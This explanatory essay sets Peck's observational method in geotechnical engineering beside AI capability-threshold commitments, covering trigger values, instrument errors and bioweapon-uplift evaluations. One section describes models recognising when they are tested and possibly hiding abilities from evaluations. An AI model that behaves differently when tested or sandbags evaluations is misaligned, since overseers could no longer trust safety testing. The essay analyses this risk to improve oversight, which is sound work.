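# What monitored engineering design teaches about AI capability-threshold commitments

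## Designing by observation, and the AI commitments that resemble it

The observational method is a way of building in soil and rock whose properties engineers don't fully know. They design the structure so that they can change it during construction, measure how it behaves, and make changes planned in advance if the measurements show they are needed. The method belongs to geotechnical engineering, the branch of civil engineering that deals with the ground, and its best-known statement is a 1969 lecture by the American engineer Ralph Peck. Since 2023, several developers of artificial intelligence have made promises with a similar structure, called threshold commitments. The developers name an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as expert help with building a biological weapon, and promise that a model with that ability will have certain protections or be held back until it does.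 The two are worth comparing because engineers have had half a century longer to find out how plans of this kind go wrong.

### The engineer's problem

A structural engineer can order steel to a specification, but a geotechnical engineer has to work with the ground already on the site, and sees very little of it before work starts. Suppose a site measures 40 metres by 60, and investigators drill one borehole, 15 centimetres across, for every 20-metre square. Real spacings vary, but these six holes would pass through about one part in 22,000 of the ground. Soil can change a lot between holes. In *What is the observational method?*, an explainer from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), Richard Ball of the consultancy CGL calls any site investigation "only a snapshot of a data point".

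A designer in this position can use a large factor of safety, in effect assuming bad ground everywhere, or rely on experience of similar sites. Peck thought the first option wasteful and the second dangerous. He preferred to leave the design open and learn what the ground was like during construction.

Peck had learned the habit from Karl Terzaghi, the founder of modern soil mechanics. Terzaghi was working for the City of Chicago on its subway, and Peck worked for him on site, first making borings and soil tests and then measuring what happened in the field. When the magazine Deep Foundations (2004) asked whether this was the birth of the observational method, Peck said that for him it was. He told the magazine Structure (2014) that, because of the measurements, contractors could no longer call the movements an act of God. The damage to streets and buildings clearly matched movements that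 his team could measure inside the tunnel. In the open cuts, the team worked out how to measure the loads in the struts that held the two sides apart.

Terzaghi described the procedure in print in 1961. Peck, in *Past and Future of Applied Soil Mechanics*, a published comment on Terzaghi's paper of that name, praised the procedure but criticized how engineers were using it. They designed for average or most probable conditions, took readings, and meant to correct whatever problems came up, without carefully assessing the worst conditions they could conceive or making a sound plan to cope with them. Peck noted that this omission can go unnoticed because, by the laws of probability, most such designs hold up anyway and the designer gets credit for economy. Similarly, if an AI developer's models never came near a threshold, its record would not show whether its plan for that threshold was sound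 or empty.

### Peck's eight steps

Peck set out the method's eight steps in the ninth Rankine lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). *The Observational Method*, a 2026 conference paper by O'Brien, Liew and two other engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, reproduces the steps in full and still recommends them as a checklist. Here they are in plainer words, applied to a basement 12 metres deep on the six-borehole site. Concrete walls hold back the soil, and steel props hold the walls apart while the crew digs. The measurements are invented.

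1. Explore the ground enough to know its general nature, pattern and properties, though not necessarily in detail. The six boreholes find stiff clay.
2. Assess the most probable conditions, and the most unfavourable departures from them that anyone can conceive. Most probably the clay is stiff throughout. At worst, an old stream channel full of soft clay runs between the boreholes. Peck remarked that geology often plays a major role here, and someone who knows how the district formed will know whether to expect channels.
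3. Design for the behaviour expected under the most probable conditions. For stiff clay, three levels of props are enough.
4. Choose what to measure, and calculate what the readings should be if the working hypothesis is right. The engineer chooses the sideways movement of the wall, and expects 8 millimetres when the dig is halfway down and 20 at the bottom.
5. Calculate the same quantities for the most unfavourable conditions that the evidence allows. With a soft channel behind the wall, the figures are 20 millimetres halfway down and 50 at the bottom.
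6. Choose in advance what to do about every significant departure that one can foresee. The engineer designs a fourth level of props, and the contractor keeps the steel on site.
7. Take the measurements and work out what the conditions really are. Halfway down, the wall on the east side has moved 15 millimetres.
8. Change the design to suit. The fourth level goes in on the east side before the crew digs any further.

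None of the eight steps mentions a trigger value, the reading at which somebody must act, but steps four and five give a range for it. At 8 millimetres of movement the basement is behaving as planned, and at 20 it has reached the worst case, so the trigger has to lie between the two. It also has to be below the performance limit, the movement at which, for example, the building next door begins to crack.

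Peck considered the sixth step the essential one. He wrote that engineers without courses of action ready for whatever develops were giving the method only "lip service". He was less strict about the other steps, and accepted that how fully engineers can follow all eight depends on the nature and complexity of the work. O'Brien and colleagues think the profession has tended to forget that caveat. They also find the third step difficult in practice, because a soil specialist, a structural engineer, a building's owner and a contractor will seldom agree on the most probable conditions, partly for non-technical reasons. On their own projects, they usually start from more cautious assumptions and relax the design as readings justify it, which engineers call progressive modification.

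### What the European code requires, and when the method is safe

The 2004 edition of Eurocode 7, the European standard for geotechnical design, was the first code of practice to explicitly permit the observational method. In *Do partial factors have a role in verifying the ultimate limit state*, Hardy, Liew and colleagues count only 221 words on it, compared with 12 pages on conventional design by calculation.

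Clause 2.7 requires designers to set acceptable limits of behaviour before construction starts. They must also assess the range of possible behaviour and show an acceptable probability that the actual behaviour will stay within the limits. They need a monitoring plan that will reveal whether it does, with instruments and analysis fast enough for the speed at which the situation could develop. For example, if soft clay could increase the basement wall's movement from 15 millimetres to the limit in four days, weekly readings would break the rule. The designers also need a plan of contingency actions. During construction, they must assess the monitoring results at appropriate stages and carry out the planned actions if behaviour passes the limits.

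The clause's demand about probability has no counterpart in Peck's eight steps. It is a useful addition because it stops a designer from starting with a scheme that will very likely need correcting. O'Brien and colleagues still consider the clause no improvement on Peck's steps, because it omits the need for designers and builders to communicate and the need to record what the crew was doing when each reading was taken.

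The next edition of Eurocode 7 is stricter about when designers may use the observational method. Its clause 4.7, reproduced in Schweckendiek and Korff's *2nd generation of Eurocode 7*, forbids the method where monitoring cannot detect "incipient failures". The clause also requires designers to prepare several complete versions of the design, so that one will match the observed behaviour when a reading reaches its threshold. Contingency measures must include ways of preventing immediate failure. The new edition fully replaces the old one by 2028.

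O'Brien and colleagues boil safe use down to four conditions:

- Engineers can obtain the critical observations reliably and soon enough.
- They can put the contingency measures in place in time.
- The ground and the structure are not prone to sudden or progressive collapse (the kind in which one part's failure overloads the next).
- The parties to the project support the method.

The method cannot be used if any of them falls short, and they must hold across all foreseeable conditions, including the worst credible ones. A contingency measure that works in stiff clay but takes too long in soft clay does not meet this requirement.

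O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions overlap. The first two matter most. Sudden collapse leaves no time to read an instrument and respond. Support matters for a similar reason, because readings come late and props go in late if the contractor does not trust the designer. The two requirements about time go back at least to Peck, who wrote in a comment on Terzaghi that engineers should not use the procedure if measurements cannot give the necessary information in time to act. Engineers have nonetheless applied it badly, and some of those attempts ended in collapse.

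Designing by observation also requires a design that can be changed during construction, because otherwise engineers cannot act on what they observe. Even on a suitable project, some decisions are final. Once the basement wall is in the ground, its depth and thickness are fixed, and only the props and the order of digging can still change.

### Planned from the start, or as a rescue

Peck distinguished two ways that teams come to use the method. In the first, which he called *ab initio*, the team plans to use it from the start. In the second, the "best way out", construction is already going wrong and the team turns to observation to prevent a failure.

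When a bad reading arrives, a team that planned ahead already has a second design, while a team attempting a rescue has to devise one. *New observational method framework and application* (Hardy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) describes what a rescue involves for a retaining wall. The engineers first establish what the crew has built and how everything has moved. They then adjust their design model until it reproduces those movements (back-analysis), use the corrected model to predict the rest of the job, and design a remedy. At Newton Station in Singapore, a crew installing the walls met an unforeseen buried channel of marine clay. The engineers had to devise a remedy after this discovery, and they found a good one, a slab of grouted soil below the bottom of the dig that served as an extra prop.

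British guidance of the past decade recognises a bold and a cautious form of planned use. In the bold form, the designer sizes the wall for the most probable ground conditions and keeps extra props in reserve. In the cautious form, the designer sizes the wall for a conservative estimate and leaves props out if the ground proves good. The bold form saves more money, because in the cautious form the thicker wall has already been paid for even if the ground is good. Hardy, Nicholson and colleagues would use the bold form only in ground that the team knows well from earlier projects, and call it "foolhardy" elsewhere.

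In a middle case, a team starts with a conventional design and economises only after finding that the ground is behaving better than predicted. One example is the western ticket hall at Tottenham Court Road station in London. By the third stage of digging, movements were smaller than forecast, so the team left out the lowest level of struts. According to ICE, this saved four weeks and £715,000.

Sources disagree about which use is most common. CSIC's *The Observational Method*, a page from an infrastructure research centre at Cambridge, lists the rescue as the most common. Hardy, Nicholson and colleagues say it is the opportunistic middle case, at least for retaining walls. Neither source gives a count. Rescues are plausibly frequent because, without a crisis, the parties have little incentive to depart from business as usual, as O'Brien, Liew and colleagues observe in *The Art of Achieving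 Agreement to use the Observational Method*, a second 2026 paper by the Mott MacDonald engineers. Even in a crisis, they note, agreement typically takes many months of advocacy.

### Threshold commitments

Karnofsky (2024) summarized the AI commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both. In 2023, Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define such policies and argue for them in public. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He is therefore a good source on what the commitments are meant to do, but a less independent judge of their merits.

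His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The capability threshold (he calls it a tripwire) is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He pictures someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. If a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer who cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

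Developers run capability evaluations to learn whether a model has crossed the threshold. Testing this directly would mean asking novices to build the weapon, so most evaluations set easier tasks, and a poor result suggests that the real ability is some way off. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once results show that the threshold is near. Engineers similarly set the trigger value short of the performance limit.

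By his account, the first such policies appeared in late 2023, after very little discussion of the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September that year. It arranged safeguards in levels loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, so it did not borrow from Peck's method, despite the resemblance.

By September 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published fairly detailed safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework rated each tracked risk as low, medium, high or critical. After accounting for safeguards, it allowed deployment only if risks were medium or below, and further development only if they were high or below. Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to use at each level. By the standard of Peck's sixth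 step, the plan was unfinished, and Google DeepMind said it intended to match safeguards to capability levels in a later version.

By then, sixteen companies had announced that they would have similar frameworks by the 2025 AI summit in France. In a joint text, they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The frameworks have kept changing. Anthropic completely rewrote its own in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May.

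### Matching the parts

The comparison between the two practices is an analogy. It can suggest requirements for a threshold commitment, for example that a developer should find out how long a safeguard takes to build before deciding where the threshold goes. But evidence that any such requirement holds for AI has to come from models and the companies that make them.

The analogy is useful for asking where a commitment starts. A developer who runs a model with ordinary safeguards and holds stronger ones in reserve is doing something close to the bold form of planned use. Karnofsky's version is more careful, since he wants evidence from evaluations that a model is reasonably far from the threshold. But he also writes that the field has "little mature science to draw on". On a building site, similarly unfamiliar ground would be a reason to begin with the stronger design and relax it later.

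Some decisions in AI development are also irreversible, as in construction, where a contractor can't thicken a wall after it is buried. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the model's protections, and the developer can't undo the release.

| In an excavation | In AI development | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The ground | The model | The ground was there before the project. Developers make the model and can go on changing it. |
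| An instrument, such as a strain gauge on a prop | A capability evaluation | A gauge responds to the load in the prop. An evaluation infers an ability from test tasks, and a different prompt or further training may bring out more. |
| The trigger value | The capability threshold | Engineers set the trigger short of the harm. Karnofsky's threshold describes the dangerous ability itself, so the margin has to come from acting on earlier test results. |
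| The contingency measure | The safeguard | Engineers can calculate the load that a prop will carry. Developers mostly learn how strong a safeguard is by having people try to break it. |

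## Choosing what to measure and whether to trust it

The engineer on the 12-metre basement chose to measure how far the wall moved sideways, but could also have chosen the load in the props, the water pressure behind the wall or the settlement of the street. Engineers call the measurements they base their decisions on the critical observations. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it picks the tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

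### One question for each instrument

The golden rule in Dunnicliff's (1998) *Geotechnical Instrumentation Reference Manual*, a training text for American highway engineers, is that an instrument should be used only if it helps to answer a specific question. The planner first predicts how the structure might fail, which raises the questions that determine what to measure. The planner then estimates how much that quantity could change, because the instrument needs enough range for the largest value and enough accuracy for the smallest one that matters. The planner chooses the instrument only after doing all this and preparing remedies for bad readings. Dunnicliff complains that some engineers instead pick an instrument first, take readings and then wonder what to do with them.

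For the basement, the engineer needs to know whether the wall is moving more than it would in stiff clay. Movement is a good thing to measure because many of the instruments that measure it respond to a large zone of ground. Readings of pressure, load or strain usually depend on conditions in a very small zone, so an engineer may need many of them before trusting the pattern. Dunnicliff also advises measuring causes along with effects. Groundwater often causes a slope to move, and an engineer who has measured both the groundwater and the movement may be able to stop the movement by draining the slope.

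O'Brien and colleagues divide a project's instruments into a primary set, used to make decisions, and a secondary set, used to understand how the ground and the structure are behaving. *Monitoring the impact of tunnel construction on existing infrastructure* (Walker, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2006) describes an example from Heathrow Airport, where a team dug a chamber 17 metres deep to launch a tunnelling machine. The team left out a steel propping frame weighing more than 60 tonnes, so it had to know promptly if the walls moved too far. For the primary readings, workers measured the distance between opposite walls with a tape four times a day. As further checks, a robotic surveying instrument measured the walls every half hour, and inclinometers measured sideways movement below ground. All three methods agreed closely, and the walls moved in by only about 8 millimetres. After that, the team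 trusted the robotic instrument enough to use it for primary readings elsewhere on the project.

Starting with the tape fits Peck's advice that the simplest measurements are the best, because they leave the least room for error and the instruments are the most likely to survive. In a survey of users that Dunnicliff cites, an average of only 75 percent of load cells and 60 percent of strain gauges kept working after installation. Peck also warned that instrumentation is "no substitute for adequate design".

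Engineers also need a baseline to compare readings with. O'Brien and colleagues want some instruments in place well before construction starts, so that engineers can learn the daily and seasonal changes. Dunnicliff (2017), in *A 13-Step Procedure for Systematic Planning of Monitoring Programmes using Geotechnical Instrumentation*, recommends at least a year of baseline readings where practicable. If the building next to the basement leans 3 millimetres every summer and comes back every winter, an engineer without a baseline could easily blame the summer movement on the digging.

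Engineers also need a log of what the crew was doing to interpret the readings. If the wall moves 4 millimetres one day, the engineer has to know whether the crew dug deeper that day, took out a prop or parked a crane beside the wall. O'Brien and colleagues find that a good log is sometimes harder to get than a reliable set of instruments.

### How good instruments mislead

To take inclinometer readings, a crew fixes a grooved casing in a near-vertical borehole, lowers a probe with a tilt sensor to the bottom, and records the tilt at regular intervals on the way up. Each tilt gives a small sideways offset, and adding the offsets from the bottom upwards gives the shape of the casing. The engineer compares this shape with the one from the first survey. The calculation assumes the bottom of the casing has stayed still. If the casing stops short of firm ground and its foot slides 10 millimetres,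 every calculated position above it is wrong by 10 millimetres. Sensors can also drift. Engineers correct for this by turning the probe through 180 degrees and repeating the survey, but they can't do this with sensors that stay in the hole.

A piezometer measures groundwater pressure at one depth. The simplest kind is an open pipe with a porous tip and a seal above it, so that only water from that depth gets in. In clay, water flows into the pipe very slowly. In one of Dunnicliff's examples, a pipe 10 millimetres across takes 15 days to register 90 percent of a change in pressure, and the dig may be metres deeper by then. A pipe without a seal, called an observation well, connects all the layers it passes through, and the water level in it tends to match the pressure in the most permeable layer. Dunnicliff suspects that observation wells remain common despite this fault mainly because drillers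 can install them without a specialist.

Strain gauges measure how much steel or concrete has stretched or shortened. Engineers usually want the load, so they multiply the strain by the material's stiffness and cross-sectional area. For a prop with 200 square centimetres of steel, a strain of 100 parts per million means a load of about 400 kilonewtons, the weight of some 40 tonnes. Dunnicliff puts the accuracy of a common type of gauge at 5 to 50 parts per million, so the calculated load could be wrong by 20 to 200 kilonewtons. Concrete also shrinks and creeps without any change in load, and the gauge registers that too. In the 2004 Nicoll Highway collapse in Singapore, gauges on struts were misleading.

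Sometimes a working instrument gives misleading readings because its support moves. At Heathrow, another robotic instrument stood on the roof of a control building and measured points on the airfield. Its readings had a strong daily cycle, which Walker and colleagues attributed to movement of the building. Levels taken by hand agreed well with the instrument's overall trend, so they could still identify the real movement of the ground.

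### From a feared harm to a judgement

A developer has to work out how dangerous a model is through a chain of inferences, whereas a crew can measure a gap directly with a tape. For biological weapons, the chain is as follows.

1. Name the harm. Someone without training uses a model's help to make and release a biological weapon.
2. Work out what ability the model would need. It would have to guide a novice through laboratory work that normally takes an expert.
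3. Choose a test to stand in for that ability.
4. Run the test and score it.
5. Judge whether the score means that the model has reached the threshold or is close to it.

Geotechnical engineers also make inferences, for example from strain to load, but they can use a formula from physics. There is no such formula for working out from an AI model's test score how much the model would really help a novice.

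Question sets are the easiest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks about practical problems in virology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used it in a format where each question comes with four to ten statements and the model must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024. When the test came out, the best model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

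An agent task gives a model a goal and leaves it to work through many steps, often with tools. Zhang and colleagues included one that posed an expert-level virology design problem. To see how models did without human help, they ran it ten times on each of four 2025 models and averaged the scores, counting every refusal as zero. The average therefore depends on both a model's ability and its willingness to do the task. A model that could solve the problem every time but refused in six of the ten runs would score 40 percent.

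The third kind of test is a trial that compares people who have a model with people who don't. It comes closest to the feared harm because it measures what the model adds to a person's own efforts. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training but were new to biology, mostly did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

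A trial in a real laboratory had very different results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models for eight weeks. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the only instruction participants got was safety training and an introduction to using models. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks.

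The control group in such a trial serves the same purpose as a baseline on a building site. In one task, growing cells, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those with only the internet. Without the control group, the first figure might look alarming.

Hong and colleagues suggest that question sets overstate how much models help novices. Unlike experts, novices often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial did not show that models were useless. The models in both trials date from 2025 and are well behind those available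 in late 2026.

The laboratory trial seems the better guide to the feared harm, since a weapon has to be made in a laboratory, but it is slow and expensive. A developer who needs an answer before a release will often have only question sets and agent tasks, and so needs to know how they can go wrong.

### Unused ability, full marks and recognised tests

A test can fail to draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call under-elicitation. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them. The novices were evidently not getting the best out of the models, and a more skilled user could expect to get more. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

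Under-elicitation makes low scores weaker evidence than high ones. If a model solves a hard problem and could not have copied the answer, it has the ability. If it fails, the cause may be a poor prompt, a missing tool or a refusal. Developers can rule out refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

A test also stops being useful when models score near the top of it, because it can no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one. This is called saturation, and it resembles a gauge at the end of its range. Anthropic reported in 2026 that, in an agent task about running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared saturated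 and relied on simulation. Such a score does not prove that the model could manipulate real people, but it offers no reassurance that it couldn't.

Tests can also be too hard. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 percent of people without models and 40.4 percent of those with them would complete the core sequence. The real rates were so low that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The equivalent mistake on a building site is to choose a gauge suited to movements of centimetres when the actual movements are a millimetre. The researchers recovered some information by tracking 22 intermediate steps, and the people with models were ahead at 21 of them. Recording partial progress would also help a developer notice when a model is approaching a threshold.

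The most troubling error arises when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Anthropic reported on this in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document describing the model and its test results. The model remarked that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. Because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, the researchers also examined the model's internal activity, and found that the model appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic, which was measuring its own model, had so far found only modest effects on behaviour, but it considered the trend worth watching closely. If the effects grew, a model might hide an ability in the tests meant to find it, and a low score would then be very weak evidence that the model lacked that ability.

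### Where soil is easier to measure

Geotechnical instruments also disturb what they measure. A stiff gauge set in concrete changes the strain around it, and an observation well lets water pass between previously separate layers. But these disturbances are physical effects of the instrument, not a response to being observed, and engineers can estimate them or design around them.

Engineers can also check their instruments against known quantities. Dunnicliff's model specification for one type of piezometer requires the maker to compare it with a pressure gauge traceable to the US national standards institute. The maker raises the pressure in ten equal steps and lowers it again, twice, and then tests the effect of temperature. AI evaluators have no reference model with a known amount of danger. The nearest thing to a calibration is the trial by Hong and colleagues, who chose their models partly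 for their scores on question sets and then measured what novices achieved with them. The trial gives a single calibration point, for the models of mid-2025. A piezometer stays the same instrument after its calibration, but the next AI model may give much more practical help, or less, at the same test score.

Engineers can't rely on calibration alone either. They calibrate hydraulic jacks in a testing machine that keeps the load aligned with the jack. On site, the load is usually a little off-centre and friction builds up inside the jack, so the engineer typically overestimates the load by 10 to 25 percent while it is rising. When engineers test whether a foundation pile can bear its load, this error is unsafe because it makes the pile seem stronger than it is. Dunnicliff recommends putting a load cell, a separate instrument for measuring force, in line with the jack.

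### Which remedies carry over

The engineering practice of using different kinds of instrument partly carries over to AI. It works best when the instruments' errors are unrelated. If two tests each miss a dangerous ability one time in five and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. But if both miss it because the model recognises tests, the chance stays at one in five, and more tests of the same sort would not help. A developer therefore gains more by adding a different kind of evidence. This could be an examination of the model's internal activity, or a trial with real novices, whose questions probably look more like ordinary use than a list of exam questions does.

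Dunnicliff's second golden rule is to give monitoring tasks to the people with the greatest motivation to get good data. When a project's designer has asked for the monitoring, he advises against leaving the fieldwork to the main construction contractor, who may not care enough about its quality. He prefers the owner's consultant, or a specialist the owner hires for its qualifications rather than the lowest price. The case for using outsiders is at least as strong for AI, because a developer that tests its own model before a launch has a conflict of interest similar to the contractor's. Whoever does the testing, the results must also reach someone with the authority to act on them.

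However, outside testers need better access than customers get. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how safeguards interfered with outside evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Prompts that the safeguards flagged never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and in the company's coding tool evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model gave each answer. Evaluators who connected their own software got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to the older model. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do without its safeguards, and none of these results measures that for Fable 5. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by using models with the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) switched off.

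Peck complained that engineers too often overlook one instrument, a human eye connected to an intelligent brain. The equivalent in AI is watching how people use a model, which helped in both trials. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants about safeguards, 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting information that could also serve harmful purposes. Chat records from the laboratory trial showed that models gave novices workable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes with DNA sequences. After a release, ordinary use also gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested.

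Field observation gives weaker early warning for AI than for excavation, though. A wall in suitable ground moves visibly before it fails, so the crew has time to add a prop. Someone planning an attack may do nothing conspicuous until late, and if the developer has published the model's weights, it will have no usage records to monitor.

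## Setting trigger values from a forecast range

An engineer who trusts the readings from a wall still has to decide how much movement should trigger action. Fifteen millimetres may be harmless on one site and alarming on another. To set the trigger value, the engineer forecasts the movement under the most probable and the most unfavourable conditions, then compares both forecasts with the performance limit.

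### Two forecasts and a limit

This example uses invented figures for a retaining wall beside an old building, in an excavation deeper than the 12-metre basement. At full depth, the engineer expects the wall to move 40 millimetres under the most probable conditions and 95 millimetres under the most unfavourable. The building would suffer unacceptable damage if the wall moved 80 millimetres. The instrument that measures the movement is accurate to within 3 millimetres.

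The worst forecast, 95, exceeds the limit of 80, so bad ground could damage the building and the engineer needs a contingency measure. If the worst forecast had been 70, no ground within the expected range would have pushed the wall to its limit. If the most probable forecast had been 78, the wall would quite likely have needed correcting, and the design would probably have failed Eurocode 7's requirement for an acceptable probability of staying within the limits.

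Hardy and colleagues define "most probable" as "the probabilistic mean of all possible sets of conditions", a definition they take from earlier British guidance. Designers can average the test results from the site or back-analyse finished excavations in the same ground, which sometimes gives better values. Besides soil strength, the forecast of wall movement depends on the stiffness of the wall and props, the groundwater level and the loads on the surface.

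British guidance on retaining walls uses a milder second forecast than Peck's worst case. Gaba and McGowan, in *The new CIRIA C760 Observational Method implementation framework*, describe trigger limits set between the most probable forecast and a "characteristic" one, which is Eurocode 7's term for a cautious estimate. The estimate has to be more cautious when the structure depends on a smaller volume of soil. A long wall presses on a large volume, so weak and strong patches average out, but a pile that rests on its tip depends on the soil at one spot.

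Suppose the characteristic forecast for the invented wall is 65 millimetres. An engineer who looked only at 40 and 65 might see no danger to the building, because both are well below 80. Hardy and colleagues accept that a worst credible forecast would also fit the British framework, but leave it out for simplicity. Peck's wider range seems safer for choosing when to act.

The limit is hard to set too. O'Brien and colleagues want engineers to base it on how much bending or stretching a structure can take, because total movement may be a poor guide to damage. During tunnelling for the Heathrow Express, concrete columns in one multi-storey car park cracked after unusually small movements of 5 to 10 millimetres. Two similar-looking car parks moved further without significant damage. The damaged car park had stiff columns built in one piece with separate foundations, so a limit copied from either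 of the others would have been too high.

### Green, amber and red

Engineers often divide the possible readings into green, amber and red zones. In the green zone, work continues as planned. In the amber zone, engineers examine more closely the instruments that show a significant change. When a reading reaches the red trigger, the crew puts the contingency measure in place. The performance limit, or red limit, is above that trigger.

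O'Brien and colleagues list ten factors for engineers to consider when they set these levels. In the form of questions, the factors are:

1. Would the ground fail or deform by itself, or together with a structure?
2. How serious would the consequences be, and would they affect temporary works, permanent works or existing buildings?
3. How quickly could the movement reach a critical level?
4. How accurate and repeatable are the instruments?
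5. Does the critical reading concern one point, or the difference between two?
6. How much processing does a reading need before anyone can use it?
7. Under the most probable conditions, will the readings stay green?
8. Under the worst credible conditions, will they approach the red trigger slowly enough for the crew to respond?
9. Are the green and amber zones wide enough to avoid false or frequent alarms?
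10. Can one set of limits serve the whole project?

Most of the answers depend on the site and the structure, so O'Brien and colleagues think a prescriptive code serves engineers badly here. For the seventh question, they prefer records of similar projects to analysis alone. For the tenth, their companion paper describes a tunnel in Boston that a crew pushed under seven connected railway tracks. The ground movement had seven different sources, and the engineers controlled it all with one set of traffic-light trigger values, based on how far the rails could safely move.

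The accuracy of the instruments matters most for the top of the green zone. If the example wall moves exactly 40 millimetres, the readings will fall between 37 and 43. If the engineer ends the green zone at 41 and the errors are evenly spread, a third of the readings will be above the limit even though the wall is healthy. A crew that measures four times a day would get more than one false alarm a day on average, and would probably soon stop taking amber seriously.

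If the green zone ended at 43 millimetres, the instrument's error alone could not set off an alarm. The engineer adds another 3 millimetres because no wall matches its forecast exactly, and ends the green zone at 46 millimetres.

| Zone | Reading on the invented wall | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 46 mm | Carries on digging and measuring as planned |
| Amber | From 46 mm to the red trigger | Checks the instruments, reads them more often and forecasts the rest of the job again |
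| Red | From the red trigger upwards | Installs the extra props |

The red trigger can't be higher than 77, because a wall measured at 77 may already have moved 80. It has to be lowered further by the distance the wall could move before the extra props are in.

### What 50 millimetres says about the ground

Suppose the instrument reads 50 millimetres at full depth. The true movement is between 47 and 53, so the instrument's error can't explain the difference from the best estimate of 40. The reading is amber, and the ground or the structure is behaving worse than expected.

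If, as a rough approximation, the wall's movement is inversely proportional to the stiffness of the ground, 50 millimetres implies a stiffness of 40/50, or 80 percent of what the engineer assumed. Allowing for instrument error, the range is about 75 to 85 percent. The most unfavourable forecast corresponds to 40/95, or 42 percent. So the ground is softer than expected, but much closer to the best estimate than to the worst case.

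Real walls are more complicated, and an engineer would use back-analysis. Hardy and colleagues recommend comparing the shape of the wall with the prediction. If the wall has bent into the expected shape but moved further than predicted, the soil is probably softer or weaker than assumed, or the wall less stiff. If the shape is different, the engineer needs to question more basic assumptions, such as how the props behave or in what order the crew dug. Even then, several combinations of soil, wall and props can reproduce the same movement, so there is no unique answer.

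The same reading halfway down would be far more worrying. Suppose the forecasts for that stage were 16 and 38 millimetres. A reading of 50 would be above both, so conditions would be worse than the engineer's "most unfavourable" ones, and props designed for those might be too weak. Yet 50 would still be amber on a scale drawn up for the full depth. A trigger has to be based on a forecast for the stage the work has reached, and setting a movement limit for each stage is one way to do this.

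### Why some projects have dropped amber

O'Brien and colleagues report that some projects now use only green and red. Engineers developed the traffic-light system about three decades ago, when instruments were less accurate and large amounts of data were harder to manage. They used the amber zone to identify which instruments to examine more closely. With better instruments and software, a team on a compact site can examine every instrument. After each stage, the engineers use back-analysis to estimate the risk that a later stage will reach the red trigger.

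O'Brien and colleagues still find three zones valuable on very large sites, or where soil and groundwater vary a lot. Teams that drop the amber zone still need early warning, which they get from a forecast corrected against measurements. Forecasts of an AI model's abilities are much less reliable, which seems a reason to keep an amber zone for AI.

### Where to begin

The designer also has to choose which of the two forecasts to build for. Peck's third step is to design for the most probable conditions and have corrections ready. Muir Wood, a British tunnelling engineer, objected in 2000 that this would usually cost more than starting with a conservative design, even if everyone could agree on what those conditions were.

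Hardy and colleagues find that a bold start saves more, but they compare the savings available if the ground turns out well, so their finding need not contradict the objection. Suppose a thinner wall saves £1 million, and adding props in the middle of the dig, while the crew stands idle, costs £3 million. The bold start then pays only if the chance of needing the props is below one in three. A design based on an average gives little assurance that the chance is that low, because the ground may well be worse than average about half the time, though not always by enough to need props.

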